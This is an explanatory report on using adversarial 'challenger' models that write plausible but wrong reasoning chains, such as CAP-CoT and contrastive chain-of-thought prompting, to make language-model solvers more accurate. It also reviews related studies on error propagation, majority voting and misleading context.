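# Adversarial challenger agents that write plausible wrong reasoning to strengthen a language-model solver

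## Step-by-step solvers and the idea of an opponent that argues wrongly

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such models now normally handle arithmetic, logic and questions that need several facts at once by writing out a series of steps, called a reasoning chain, that ends in an answer. In the designs described here, a second model, or the same model under different instructions, writes reasoning chains that are plausible but wrong. The designers use these flawed chains to make the first model more accurate or harder to mislead.

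The solver is the model whose answers the designers want to improve, and the challenger writes wrong solutions. It isn't obvious that bad reasoning could help a solver reason well. The argument for it starts with how solvers make mistakes.

### Reasoning in written steps

A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts writing. In the early 2020s, researchers commonly filled it with a few sample questions and their bare answers, followed by the new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each sample. In one sample, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The added working states that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, before giving the answer, 11. With eight such samples in the prompt, the largest models more than doubled their score on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school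 word problems.

Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the steps helps. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or gave its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps at all. So the content of the steps matters, and the steps have to come before the answer. Kojima and colleagues later found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", without any worked examples, already helps on many benchmarks, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it often helps less than a prompt written for the task.

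Current models mostly reason step by step without being asked. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked several models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times each. Telling the models to think step by step raised scores by about 3% for two models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini, and lowered them by about as much for a third, Gemini Flash 2.5. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 downloadable models not to show any working under any circumstances, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. Models now readily produce chains of reasoning, but getting them to produce sound ones is still hard.

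### How one slip carries through

A chain can look competent from the first line to the last and end in a wrong number. Here are Roger's tennis balls again, with one slip:

1. Two cans of three balls each make 2 + 3 = 5 new balls.
2. Roger started with 5 balls, and 5 + 5 = 10.
3. The answer is 10.

The only error is in line 1, which adds where the problem calls for multiplication. Line 2 does correct arithmetic on line 1's result, and line 3 follows from line 2, so a reader who checks each line only against the one above will find no error after the first. This makes it unclear whether to mark line 2 right or wrong. The dataset behind *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the question by keeping each chain only up to its first wrong step.

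Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of reasoning that had led a 137-billion-parameter model to wrong answers. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right except for a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. They also read 50 chains with correct answers, two of which had reached the right answer by coincidence.

The samples are small and the model is old, but more recent work finds a similar pattern. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a much stronger model, with human checks, judge every segment of a small reasoning model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Over 85% of the breaks from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the chain. After the break, the text stayed locally plausible and consistent with its false premise, and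 it tended to run longer than a correct solution. When the researchers restarted the failed chains from the last valid segment, at least one of the new continuations reached the right answer in more than 20% of cases. In those cases the model was evidently able to solve the problem but made a wrong step, which a well-aimed warning might prevent.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives older evidence that models can recognise errors they defend. The paper introduces questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

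All of these are on-policy errors, meaning the model makes them by itself. Errors planted from outside can behave quite differently. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a 9-billion-parameter model had solved, altered one step of its chain, cut off everything after that step and made the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, compared with 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult logic and language tasks. In the other cases the model either ignored the bad step or corrected it. The kind of alteration differed between the datasets, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but in a matched test, altered numbers still did far more damage in hard arithmetic than in easy arithmetic.

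A model's recoverability is the share of problems it still solves after someone plants an error in its reasoning. Recoverability can be high on easy problems simply because the model barely uses the written steps there. A solver that reaches the right answer despite planted errors may still make its own errors as often as before, so an improvement in either recoverability or error rate doesn't establish an improvement in the other.

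### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

Changing either a solver's prompt or its weights can alter what it does. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has set and that determine how the model continues any text. Anyone who can send the model text can write a new prompt, which takes effect at once and leaves the weights unchanged, but its influence ends when the text is removed. Wei and colleagues stressed that prompting needs no large training set and lets one copy of the model serve many tasks. Changing the weights requires further training, with the access and computing power that this takes, and the result stays in the model whatever the next prompt contains. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a "harness" of prompts, tools and memory. It counts a change in either part as a change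 in the agent, so by this definition a solver can improve even if its weights stay the same.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, divides the post-training of language models into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. In preference tuning, it learns to satisfy a learned judge, usually one trained on people's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a program replaces the learned judge.

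During training, the model writes several attempts at the same problem. A program compares each final answer with an answer key or, if the task was to write code, runs the code against tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. This process repeats over many thousands of problems. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every one fails, the model learns nothing from it under the common version of the method, which relies on differences between attempts. The most useful problems are therefore those at the edge of the model's ability, which it solves only some of the time.

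In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model this way, with 16 attempts per question. The program rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout, and did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches without being explicitly taught to. Ordinary training on correct answers therefore already produces some of the self-checking that a challenger is meant to encourage. In a related result, Jia and Mu found that fewer planted errors carried through to the answers of a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

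A checker that looks only at final answers does not examine the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the correct answer of 11 through two mistakes that cancel out earns full reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, classifies such a solution as a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. It also reports that checkers reject some correct answers. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

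### Temperature and the majority vote

At each point in a chain, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sampling temperature controls how strongly the choice of token favours the most likely ones. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 about 67% and 33%. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, the same question can produce a different chain on each run, and sometimes a different answer.

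Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used that variation in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method, self-consistency, samples multiple chains for one question, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. It requires no additional training or new prompts. With 40 chains per question at temperature 0.7, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

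The method can work even for a model that is usually wrong. If three chains out of ten reach the correct answer, 11, and the other seven scatter over 10, 13, 16 and 30, with no more than two on any of these, then 11 wins, although a single chain is right only 30% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same argument, also using 30%. The result depends on the wrong answers being scattered. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) observes that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, further samples only strengthen the wrong majority.

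That has become more of a concern with reasoning models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. Voting remained useful because the models were also wrong less often. On a standard mathematics set, a vote over eight samples captured about a quarter of the possible remaining improvement in either mode. Althoubi also tried 280 combinations of model, dataset and confidence-weighted voting scheme, and none reliably beat unweighted voting.

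The better objection to self-consistency is that it uses many more tokens. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer competition problems up to 15 times each and used another model to pick the most consistent answer. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6%, but this took roughly 15 times as many tokens. The study was small and the model could already solve nearly all the problems, so the result is little evidence about harder ones.

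Self-consistency is still the baseline that a more elaborate method has to beat. A challenger also uses computation, because a model must generate every flawed chain and every critique. An equal-budget comparison gives both methods the same number of tokens. If a solver with an opponent only matches a solver that votes under that budget, the opponent has made the method more complex without improving its results.

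### The three roles and where they act

Many of these designs need only the solver and the challenger. Some add a feedback agent, which compares the two chains and proposes changes to both prompts. *CAP-CoT* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses all three roles, and one underlying model plays each of them under different instructions. With Roger's tennis balls, the challenger might write the chain that ends in 10. The feedback agent could then suggest that, before adding two numbers, the solver check whether one of them is a quantity per container. It could also direct the challenger to a different weakness for the next cycle of solving, challenging, comparing and updating.

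For this to work, the challenger's chain of reasoning has to be a hard negative, a wrong example that is hard to tell from a right one. An obviously wrong answer, such as "Roger has a million tennis balls", would teach the solver nothing.

Systems can use flawed reasoning chains at several stages. CAP-CoT uses them to shape the solver's prompt, and the opponent is no longer running when a user asks a question. In other systems, the challenger argues with the solver while it answers, which adds computation to every question and may lead the solver to abandon a correct answer. Flawed chains can also be used to train either the solver or a separate checker, a model that judges whether a step or a solution is correct. Training requires the most resources up front and is the only one of these approaches that can permanently change the solver itself.

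### What "adversarial" and "robust" mean

The challengers in this report produce wrong reasoning about the task. This differs from adversarial prompting in AI safety, which usually means trying to make a model produce forbidden output, such as instructions for a weapon. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction by calling their opponent "task-semantic".

The idea of improving a system by giving it an opponent is older than language models. Zong and colleagues trace it to the generative adversarial network of 2014, in which one network makes fake images, another learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves with the other. In adversarial training, researchers likewise build difficult counterexamples and train a model to handle them. By 2017, a version for control systems had an adversary push a simulated machine off balance so that its controller learned to withstand real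 disturbances. In 2024, the idea was applied to language through self-play, with a model training against itself in a game where a player tries to make the other say a secret word. Unlike a push or a fake image, a challenger's text has to make an argument, and a person or another system has to recognize that the argument is wrong.

Claims about robustness can refer to very different things. One is stability, or whether the solver gives the same answer when it runs again. Meincke and colleagues found that stability can get worse while average accuracy improves. Step-by-step instructions generally raised the average for models without built-in reasoning, but the share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2%. Stability has little value by itself, since a solver can give the same wrong answer every time.

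Robustness can also mean resisting misleading context, such as an irrelevant fact in the question, a planted wrong step or an opponent's false argument, or coping with a reworded problem. Chen and colleagues cite work in which reordering the premises without changing the task caused large drops in accuracy. A solver may do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and none of them replaces clean accuracy, the share of problems it solves when nobody has added anything misleading.

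## Fixed wrong examples in the solver's prompt

The simplest way to use flawed reasoning is to put it in the prompt next to sound reasoning. Each example has a question, a correct worked solution and an incorrect one, with labels marking which to imitate and which to avoid. If Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, the correct solution would multiply 2 by 3 and end in 11, while the incorrect one would add them and end in 10. A designer writes these examples once and reuses them for every question. This method doesn't involve a challenger, but a challenger would be pointless if solvers could not learn from seeing a mistake.

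### Invalid reasoning that cost little

An early experiment suggested that solvers barely respond to mistakes in their examples. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the examples in a step-by-step prompt with invalid reasoning, without telling the model. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and the problem is to find how many are left after they eat 35. The rewritten solution starts with the sister's 10 extra chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39, the right answer.

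With these wrong examples in its prompt, text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 39.5% of a sample of GSM8K problems, compared with 48.5% with valid examples and 15.4% with examples that gave only answers. When its answer was right, its reasoning was almost always sound. Accuracy fell further, to 23.1%, when the steps in the examples were out of order, and to 11.0%, below the answer-only prompt, when the steps were unrelated to the question. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had already learned to reason in its original training, and that the examples mainly showed it what form an answer should take.

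If a solver still reasons well when its examples are nonsense, it may not be using their content, in which case showing it mistakes may not help it avoid them. But the prompt in this experiment presented the nonsense as correct, so the results don't show how a solver responds to errors labeled as wrong.

The finding also depends on the number of examples. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) swapped the arithmetic operators in worked solutions, such as plus for minus, but left the final answers unchanged. Four or five such examples made little difference, but forty halved accuracy on GSM8K. Models can tolerate errors in training too. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained only on solutions with wrong final answers kept most of the improvement that correct solutions gave. This may be partly because a solution with a wrong answer can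 still contain many good steps.

### Labelling the wrong solution as wrong

In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this puzzle by pairing each valid solution with an invalid one marked as a wrong explanation. They first compared five kinds of wrong solution on GPT-3.5-Turbo. One kind contained logical mistakes, like the chocolate example. The other four were made by shuffling the numbers and names, replacing them with irrelevant ones, shuffling the wording, or replacing the wording with irrelevant text.

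All five kinds of wrong solution raised the average score on GSM8K and Bamboogle, a small set of factual questions. The score was 55.0% with valid solutions alone, 60.8% with logical mistakes, and between 64.3% and 66.6% with the other kinds. The solutions with logical mistakes read most like real reasoning, and they helped least. This is only weak evidence against designs that rely on plausible errors, because the test covered one model and 625 questions.

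For the main experiment, Chia and colleagues chose the kind of wrong example with numbers and names out of order, because a program can produce it by finding the numbers, equations and names in a correct solution and shuffling their positions. In one correct solution, James writes 12 pages of letters a week, or 12 × 52 = 624 a year. In the shuffled version, he writes each friend 624 pages a week, and the yearly total is 12. Each prompt had four examples.

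| Benchmark | Examples with answers only | Examples with right solutions | Examples with right and wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| AQuA | 29.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| GSM-Hard | 11.2% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| SVAMP | 69.3% | 67.2% | 81.6% |
| ASDIV | 75.8% | 70.8% | 84.4% |
| Bamboogle | 12.0% | 40.8% | 56.8% |
| StrategyQA | 59.4% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

The gains over ordinary step-by-step examples run from 4 to 16 points. This comparison overstates the new method's benefit on SVAMP, ASDIV and StrategyQA, where the ordinary examples did worse than bare answers. On StrategyQA, the new method leads ordinary examples by 10.4 points but bare answers by only 6.8. A single chain from the contrastive prompt also beat a majority vote over ordinary chains on all seven benchmarks, but this is less impressive because the vote was unusually weak in this experiment, adding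 only 1.8 points on GSM8K.

The contrastive prompt is also longer, and the extra length alone might help. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) controlled for length. Its prompt contained eight labelled pairs of wrong and right solutions, with real mistakes collected from older and weaker models. Seven models were tested on four sets of mathematics problems, where they had to solve new problems, judge whole answers or single steps, and repair wrong answers. The pairs beat eight correct solutions in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. They also beat fourteen correct solutions, a prompt of about the same length, in more than 80% of the combinations.

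Those percentages count wins of any size and pool all the tasks. On solving new problems, the average gain over eight correct solutions was only 1.6 points, compared with 4.4 for repairing answers and 5.6 for judging whole answers. Labelled mistakes seem to help a model recognise and fix errors more than they help it avoid them. Some of the largest gains also came in large part from the longer prompt. One model, Command R+ Refresh, rose from 75.6% to 86.3% on GSM8K with the wrong solutions added, but six more correct examples alone raised it to 85.2%.

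Alazraki and colleagues also tried adding an explanation of each mistake. On solving, prompts with explanations scored 1.9 points lower on average than prompts with the same pairs alone. Explaining errors can therefore make a solver perform worse, which is a risk for a feedback agent that writes such explanations.

### Asking the solver for its own wrong answer

A shuffled solution is not a mistake the solver is likely to make. In *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, Yao (2024) dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer" after the question. A second prompt then extracts the answer the model labeled correct. On GSM8K, the added sentence raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35.9% to 88.8%. "Let's think step by step" reached 90.9%, so most of the rise probably came from getting the model to write out its working. On a task asking for the last letters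 of four words, accuracy was 23.4% with the contrastive sentence and 90.2% with the step-by-step one.

Some of the benefit seems to come from the wrong answer. GPT-4 scored 75.9% on GSM8K when asked only for a correct answer, 13 points less than when asked for both a correct and a wrong one. On AQuA, a multiple-choice set, it scored higher when asked only for the correct answer (71.7%) than when asked for both (62.2%).

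Yao tested a prompt that asks for the wrong answer first, which could let the model steer away from it. This prompt did worse than the main prompt on three of four datasets. In the printed examples from the main prompt, the correct answer comes first, so the wrong answer cannot have informed it and any benefit has to come from the request itself. The labels were also unreliable on hard questions. In 23 of 120 problems that the method failed, the answer labeled wrong was correct. Chen and colleagues later used contrastive prompting as a baseline for CAP-CoT.

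### From fixed examples to an adversarial loop

*Chain-of-Thought Prompt Optimization via Adversarial Learning* (2025) introduced adv-CoT, which rewrites the examples and instructions over several rounds. It adapts the generative adversarial network to prompts and leaves the weights alone. A generator, which is the solver, answers questions step by step. A discriminator sees a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is the genuine one from the dataset or a generated fake. One formula scores the contest:

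J = E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))]

Here x is a question, y its genuine answer, G(x) the generator's answer and D the discriminator's confidence that an answer is genuine. E is the average over the sampled questions. J is high when the discriminator accepts genuine answers and rejects generated ones. Changes to the discriminator's prompt should raise J, and changes to the generator's prompt should lower it.

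Each round works as follows:

1. The system samples a few examples, usually five, and calculates J.
2. It collects the generator's answers that the discriminator rejected, along with the discriminator's own misjudgments.
3. A third role, the proposer, reads these cases and writes one sentence of advice, which may not mention details from them.
4. A fourth role, the modifier, drafts a new instruction or new examples. The system keeps the first draft that moves J the right way.

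When users ask questions, the trained discriminator stays on as a verifier and picks the answer it trusts most from three candidates.

Adv-CoT is a step towards a challenger because the prompt now changes in response to errors. But no role in it writes wrong reasoning on purpose. The solver makes the errors itself, and the discriminator only tries to detect them. The formula also rewards the discriminator for rejecting correct generated answers, which is a poor incentive for judging correctness.

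The tests covered twelve datasets: six of commonsense and factual questions, four of arithmetic and two of symbol puzzles. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, the average gain was 4.44 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 1.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.98 for Llama-3-8B. The Llama-3-8B gain was not statistically significant. The baseline generated one reasoning chain per question while adv-CoT chose among three, so the two methods did not have equal budgets. In a separate test on AQuA, the rewritten prompts alone scored 64.5%. Adding the verifier raised this to 70.0%, and a majority vote over ten chains raised it to 71.2%.

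The process was also unstable. On a set of sports questions, accuracy fell from 88.7% after three rounds to 57.5% after four, with five examples in both cases.

### When wrong material misleads

Wrong text in a prompt can also seriously harm a model's performance. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put incorrect answers to the current question into the conversation without marking them as wrong, presenting them either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies. Their experiments covered ten models and ten tasks, some open-ended. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy fell by an average of 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding.

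These errors did not have to be convincing. For multiple-choice questions, Nam and colleagues picked a wrong option at random and repeated it ten times in the conversation. When seven smaller models then answered incorrectly, they chose that option between 75% and 99% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. A model's earlier performance on a question was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the repeated error.

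A wrong attempt in the prompt can lower a solver's accuracy even when it is labelled as wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two failed attempts at the question they were about to answer, with instructions to check each attempt first. Most of the downloadable models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. The largest proprietary models lost much less, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.75% on one set both with and without a failed attempt. When told outright that the attempt was wrong, the models tested still did substantially worse than with no attempt, except on a test that relies mostly on knowledge.

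In the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, players combine four numbers to make 24, so a program can measure how closely two solutions match in structure. The models rejected the failed attempt's answer but kept part of its approach. Even with the warning, their new solutions were closer in structure to the failed attempt than solutions written from scratch were.

These results need not contradict the gains from labelled pairs. Chia et al. and Alazraki et al. showed the solver mistakes on other questions, each with its correction, so it had no wrong answer to copy for the question it was solving. The harmful errors were about the question being solved and came without a correct solution. A wrong example is therefore most likely to help when it is labelled as wrong, paired with the correct solution and taken from a different problem. None of these studies varied all three factors together on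 the same models, so the separate effect of each remains uncertain.

Training can reduce the harm. Nam and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompts during reinforcement learning and rewarded the correct final answer as usual. Averaged over three small models, accuracy in misleading conversations was 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when the error was presented as the model's own, and 60% higher when it came from the user. But the strongest of the three, Qwen3-4B, gained about 20 points on social reasoning and nothing on average on logical reasoning. The training also did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. It restored ability that bad context had suppressed rather than making the models better solvers.

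### Why a fixed example loses value

Even a well-chosen example helps less as solvers improve. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that correct worked examples still helped older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B with mathematics, but brought no real gain for the stronger Qwen2.5 models. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" often made little difference to those models. If a solver ignores correct examples, it will probably ignore the wrong ones beside them. A stronger solver may also have stopped making the mistake shown in the wrong example.

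Solvers that do attend to their examples can copy too much from them. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models correct, high-quality solutions to similar problems. One example lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models treated the similar problem as the same one and carried over steps that did not fit. So a close example can mislead a solver even when it contains no error, which is a difficulty for hard negatives because their value depends on being close.

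To fix this, they had the model compare the two problems, write down what carries over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example's solution. GPT-4.1's score on the same competition rose from 34% to 48%. This suggests giving the solver a lesson drawn from an example instead of the example itself. Another option is to replace the examples as the solver changes, a choice that also comes up when errors are planted in training. CAP-CoT combines the two ideas.

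## How a model is prompted to write convincing wrong reasoning

CAP-CoT's challenger writes a new flawed chain of reasoning for each question instead of drawing on a stock of prepared mistakes. It uses the same underlying model as the solver and differs only in its prompt, so the quality of the flawed chains depends on that prompt and on how well a model can write wrong reasoning on purpose.

### The parts of the challenger's prompt

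In their example prompt, Chen and colleagues assign the model the role of an adversarial challenger, whose goal is to write a plausible but incorrect chain of reasoning that will test the solver, rather than to solve the problem. They then ask for reasoning that reads just like a sound solution but hides a particular error, which a careless solver would miss and which is "logically fatal to the final answer". These demands conflict, because a small slip that is easy to miss may leave the answer unchanged, and an error that is sure to change the answer is often easier to see.

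The prompt has a slot for an error strategy after the objective. In the first cycle, the slot contains the definition of an error type from a short list. In later cycles, it contains an instruction from the feedback agent, such as to keep the arithmetic correct but misread the direction of a constraint early in the reasoning.

The prompt then sets rules for carrying out the strategy. The challenger must avoid obvious nonsense and keep a clear step-by-step structure. It may plant an error only as the strategy requires and must keep everything else coherent, which also makes it possible to compare its chain with the solver's. Its final answer must be wrong. The prompt ends with the question.

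Chen and colleagues summarise the process in a formula:

C_C = G(P_C + Q)

Q is the question, P_C is the challenger's prompt, and the plus sign joins the two texts. G is the underlying model, and C_C is the flawed chain it writes. The solver uses the same model and question with its own prompt, P_S, so the two roles have the same knowledge and ability. The challenger's input does not include the solver's chain. The challenger can target the solver's weaknesses only through what the feedback agent has written into P_C, and in the first cycle it has no information about the solver.

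### Four starting families of error

The short list for the first cycle has four families. The table defines each one and gives an invented example, based on a problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each.

| Family | What the challenger does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Leaves out a necessary step or check | Adds the 2 cans straight to the 5 balls and gets 7 |
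| Confusion | Uses a related but wrong concept, quantity or condition | Takes the 3 balls in one can for the whole purchase and gets 8 |
| Fuzzy | Covers a gap in the argument with vague language | Writes that the cans "roughly double" what Roger had, and gets 10 |
| Wrapper | Puts a wrong central step inside a fluent explanation | Lists all the quantities neatly, adds 2 + 3 to get 5 new balls, and double-checks that 5 + 5 = 10 |

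The families overlap, since a wrapper is built around a wrong step that could itself be a confusion or a jump. Chen and colleagues do not claim the list is complete. They use it to start the process, and starting with just one family made little difference to the final accuracy.

For each question in the first cycle, the system picks one or two families of flaws. One flaw is often enough for the feedback agent to identify the faulty step. Two flaws can work together, as when smooth wording hides a missing check. With more than two, the feedback agent would struggle to identify which one made the answer wrong.

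In the second and third cycles, the challenger often wrote errors that were not on the list. It produced candidate answers without checking them against the problem's conditions, relied on an unstated premise, reversed an inequality or a logical condition, or swapped cause and effect while keeping each step plausible. Chen and colleagues give no counts of these patterns. Some are narrower versions of the original families, since failing to check a candidate answer is a kind of jump. These narrower errors may still be progress, because a solver can act more easily on a warning about unchecked candidates than on one about missing steps in general.

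### Average speed and florps

One of the paper's examples uses the confusion family. Alice drives 100 miles at 50 mph and then 100 miles at 25 mph, and the question asks for her average speed over the whole trip. The solver divided total distance by total time. The first 100 miles take 2 hours and the next 100 take 4, so Alice covers 200 miles in 6 hours, or about 33.3 mph. The challenger's chain was shorter:

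1. The trip has two speeds, 50 mph and 25 mph.
2. Their average is (50 + 25) / 2 = 37.5 mph.
3. The answer is 37.5 mph.

A reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is giving both speeds equal weight. That would be right if Alice had driven for the same time at each speed, but she spent twice as long at 25 mph. The feedback agent judged the solver's calculation correct but its justification too brief. In its next attempt, the solver explained why it could not simply average the speeds, and again answered 33.3 mph.

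Another example uses the wrapper family and made-up words. All florps are glibs, and some glibs are drams. Does it have to be true that some florps are drams? The challenger argued that it does:

1. All florps are glibs, so the florps lie inside the set of glibs.
2. Some glibs are drams, so part of the set of glibs consists of drams.
3. The florps must therefore include at least one member of that part.
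4. The conclusion must be true.

Lines 1 and 2 are correct. Line 3 relies on the false assumption that two groups inside the same set must overlap. Suppose there are only two glibs, a and b, where a is the only florp and b is the only dram. Then both premises hold, but no florp is a dram. The solver had correctly answered that the conclusion was not necessarily true, but it gave this counterexample only after the feedback.

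In both cases the solver was right from the start, so the cycle improved only its explanation. Only the paper's remaining example, about a square root, begins with a wrong answer from the solver. The errors in the other two are also standard textbook mistakes, which the model has probably seen many times in training. Inventing an equally persuasive error for an unfamiliar competition problem is likely to be much harder.

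### Being wrong without an answer key

To be reliably wrong on purpose, a writer has to know the right answer, avoid it, and make another answer seem to follow from the reasoning. CAP-CoT's prompt requires an answer that differs from the true one, but Chen and colleagues withhold the benchmark's correct answer from all three roles, which makes the right answer harder to know. As a result, the method could also run on questions without an answer key, and the key cannot leak into the solver's prompt, but the challenger's chain is not guaranteed to be wrong.

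GPT-4o-mini, the default model in CAP-CoT, missed about a fifth of the competition problems in the MATH dataset under an ordinary step-by-step prompt. When the model would get a problem wrong, the challenger may avoid a wrong answer that it has mistaken for the correct one. Its chain will usually still end in a wrong answer, because a numerical problem has many possible wrong answers. But on a yes-or-no question like the one about florps, a challenger that mistakes yes for the correct answer will argue for no, which is correct. Yao's prompt for producing both a correct and a wrong answer had the same weakness on hard questions.

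If the challenger's chain happens to be correct, the feedback agent will look for a flaw in sound reasoning and may warn the solver against a valid step. CAP-CoT partly guards against this by letting the feedback agent change the solver's prompt only if it can express the flaw as a general principle. This rule keeps out advice that fits only one problem, but it can still let in a general principle that is false.

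The feedback agent is the same model as the challenger, so it matters whether a model can recognise its own deliberate mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models to write explanations, including intentionally flawed ones, and then judge whether they had met the request. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, average agreement was 0.79 for wrong answers with wrong reasons and 0.58 for right answers with wrong reasons. The models usually recognised the flaws they had planted, but less reliably when the final answer gave them no clue. A disagreement could mean that the model failed at either the writing or the judging.

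### Giving the challenger the answer

Other designers give the writer the correct answer. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* to produce flawed openings that they could plant in another model's reasoning. In their template, they include the correct answer with the note "do NOT arrive at this" and ask for "ONE subtle error". The writer must then reason logically from the error towards a wrong answer, without mentioning it, and stop after a single step.

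For a geometry problem with a regular heptagon, GPT-4o-mini wrote that each interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides measures 180n/(n − 2) degrees. The correct formula is 180(n − 2)/n. The false version looks right, but a solver that tries it with seven sides will easily see the error, because it gives 252 degrees instead of about 128.6 and every interior angle of a regular polygon is less than 180. The flawed text stops before the final answer, so a program cannot confirm that it is wrong by comparing an answer with the key.

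Starting from a correct chain of reasoning and breaking it can be safer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to make minimal edits to chains that had led a model to the right answer, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, so that they implied the opposite answer. GPT-5 was not allowed to state that answer in the edited chain, which left the model a chance to recover. The researchers did this separately for each model so that the flawed chains resembled its own reasoning.

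A model can fail to write convincing wrong reasoning even when it knows both the right answer and the wrong one it should reach. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 both answers to school word problems and asked for reasoning that led to the wrong one. Their prompt is much stricter than CAP-CoT's. It has the model play a confident seventh-grader, silently choose one mistake before writing, and commit to it from the first sentence. Every calculation must be correct by itself, so that the error lies in the method. The model may not use words such as "wait", "actually" and "oops". If no plausible mistake leads to the wrong answer, it may reply that the answer is unreachable.

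Ikram and colleagues call one recurring failure "correct-then-fudge". In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the target wrong answer was 4. The model set up the right equation, found 10, and then subtracted 6, a number that does not appear in the problem, to reach 4. Such a chain is wrong but contains no mistake that a solver could learn to avoid.

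Ikram and colleagues had another model rate the realism of 26,584 such chains. It gave 67.3% the top score and 23.8% the lowest, which was for chains that forced the reasoning toward the target answer. The researchers then hid each chain's final answer and gave the reasoning to a small model they had trained to continue flawed work without repairing it. This model reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of the chains. Part of the shortfall may come from the small model, which recovered the wrong answer in only 70.2% of cases on its original test. Still, many chains that read like real mistakes did not lead to the intended answer.

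The combined filters also let some bad chains through. In one chain that Ikram and colleagues kept, the model correctly works out that a driver must average 90 mph, then abandons that answer for the target answer of 60 without a good reason.

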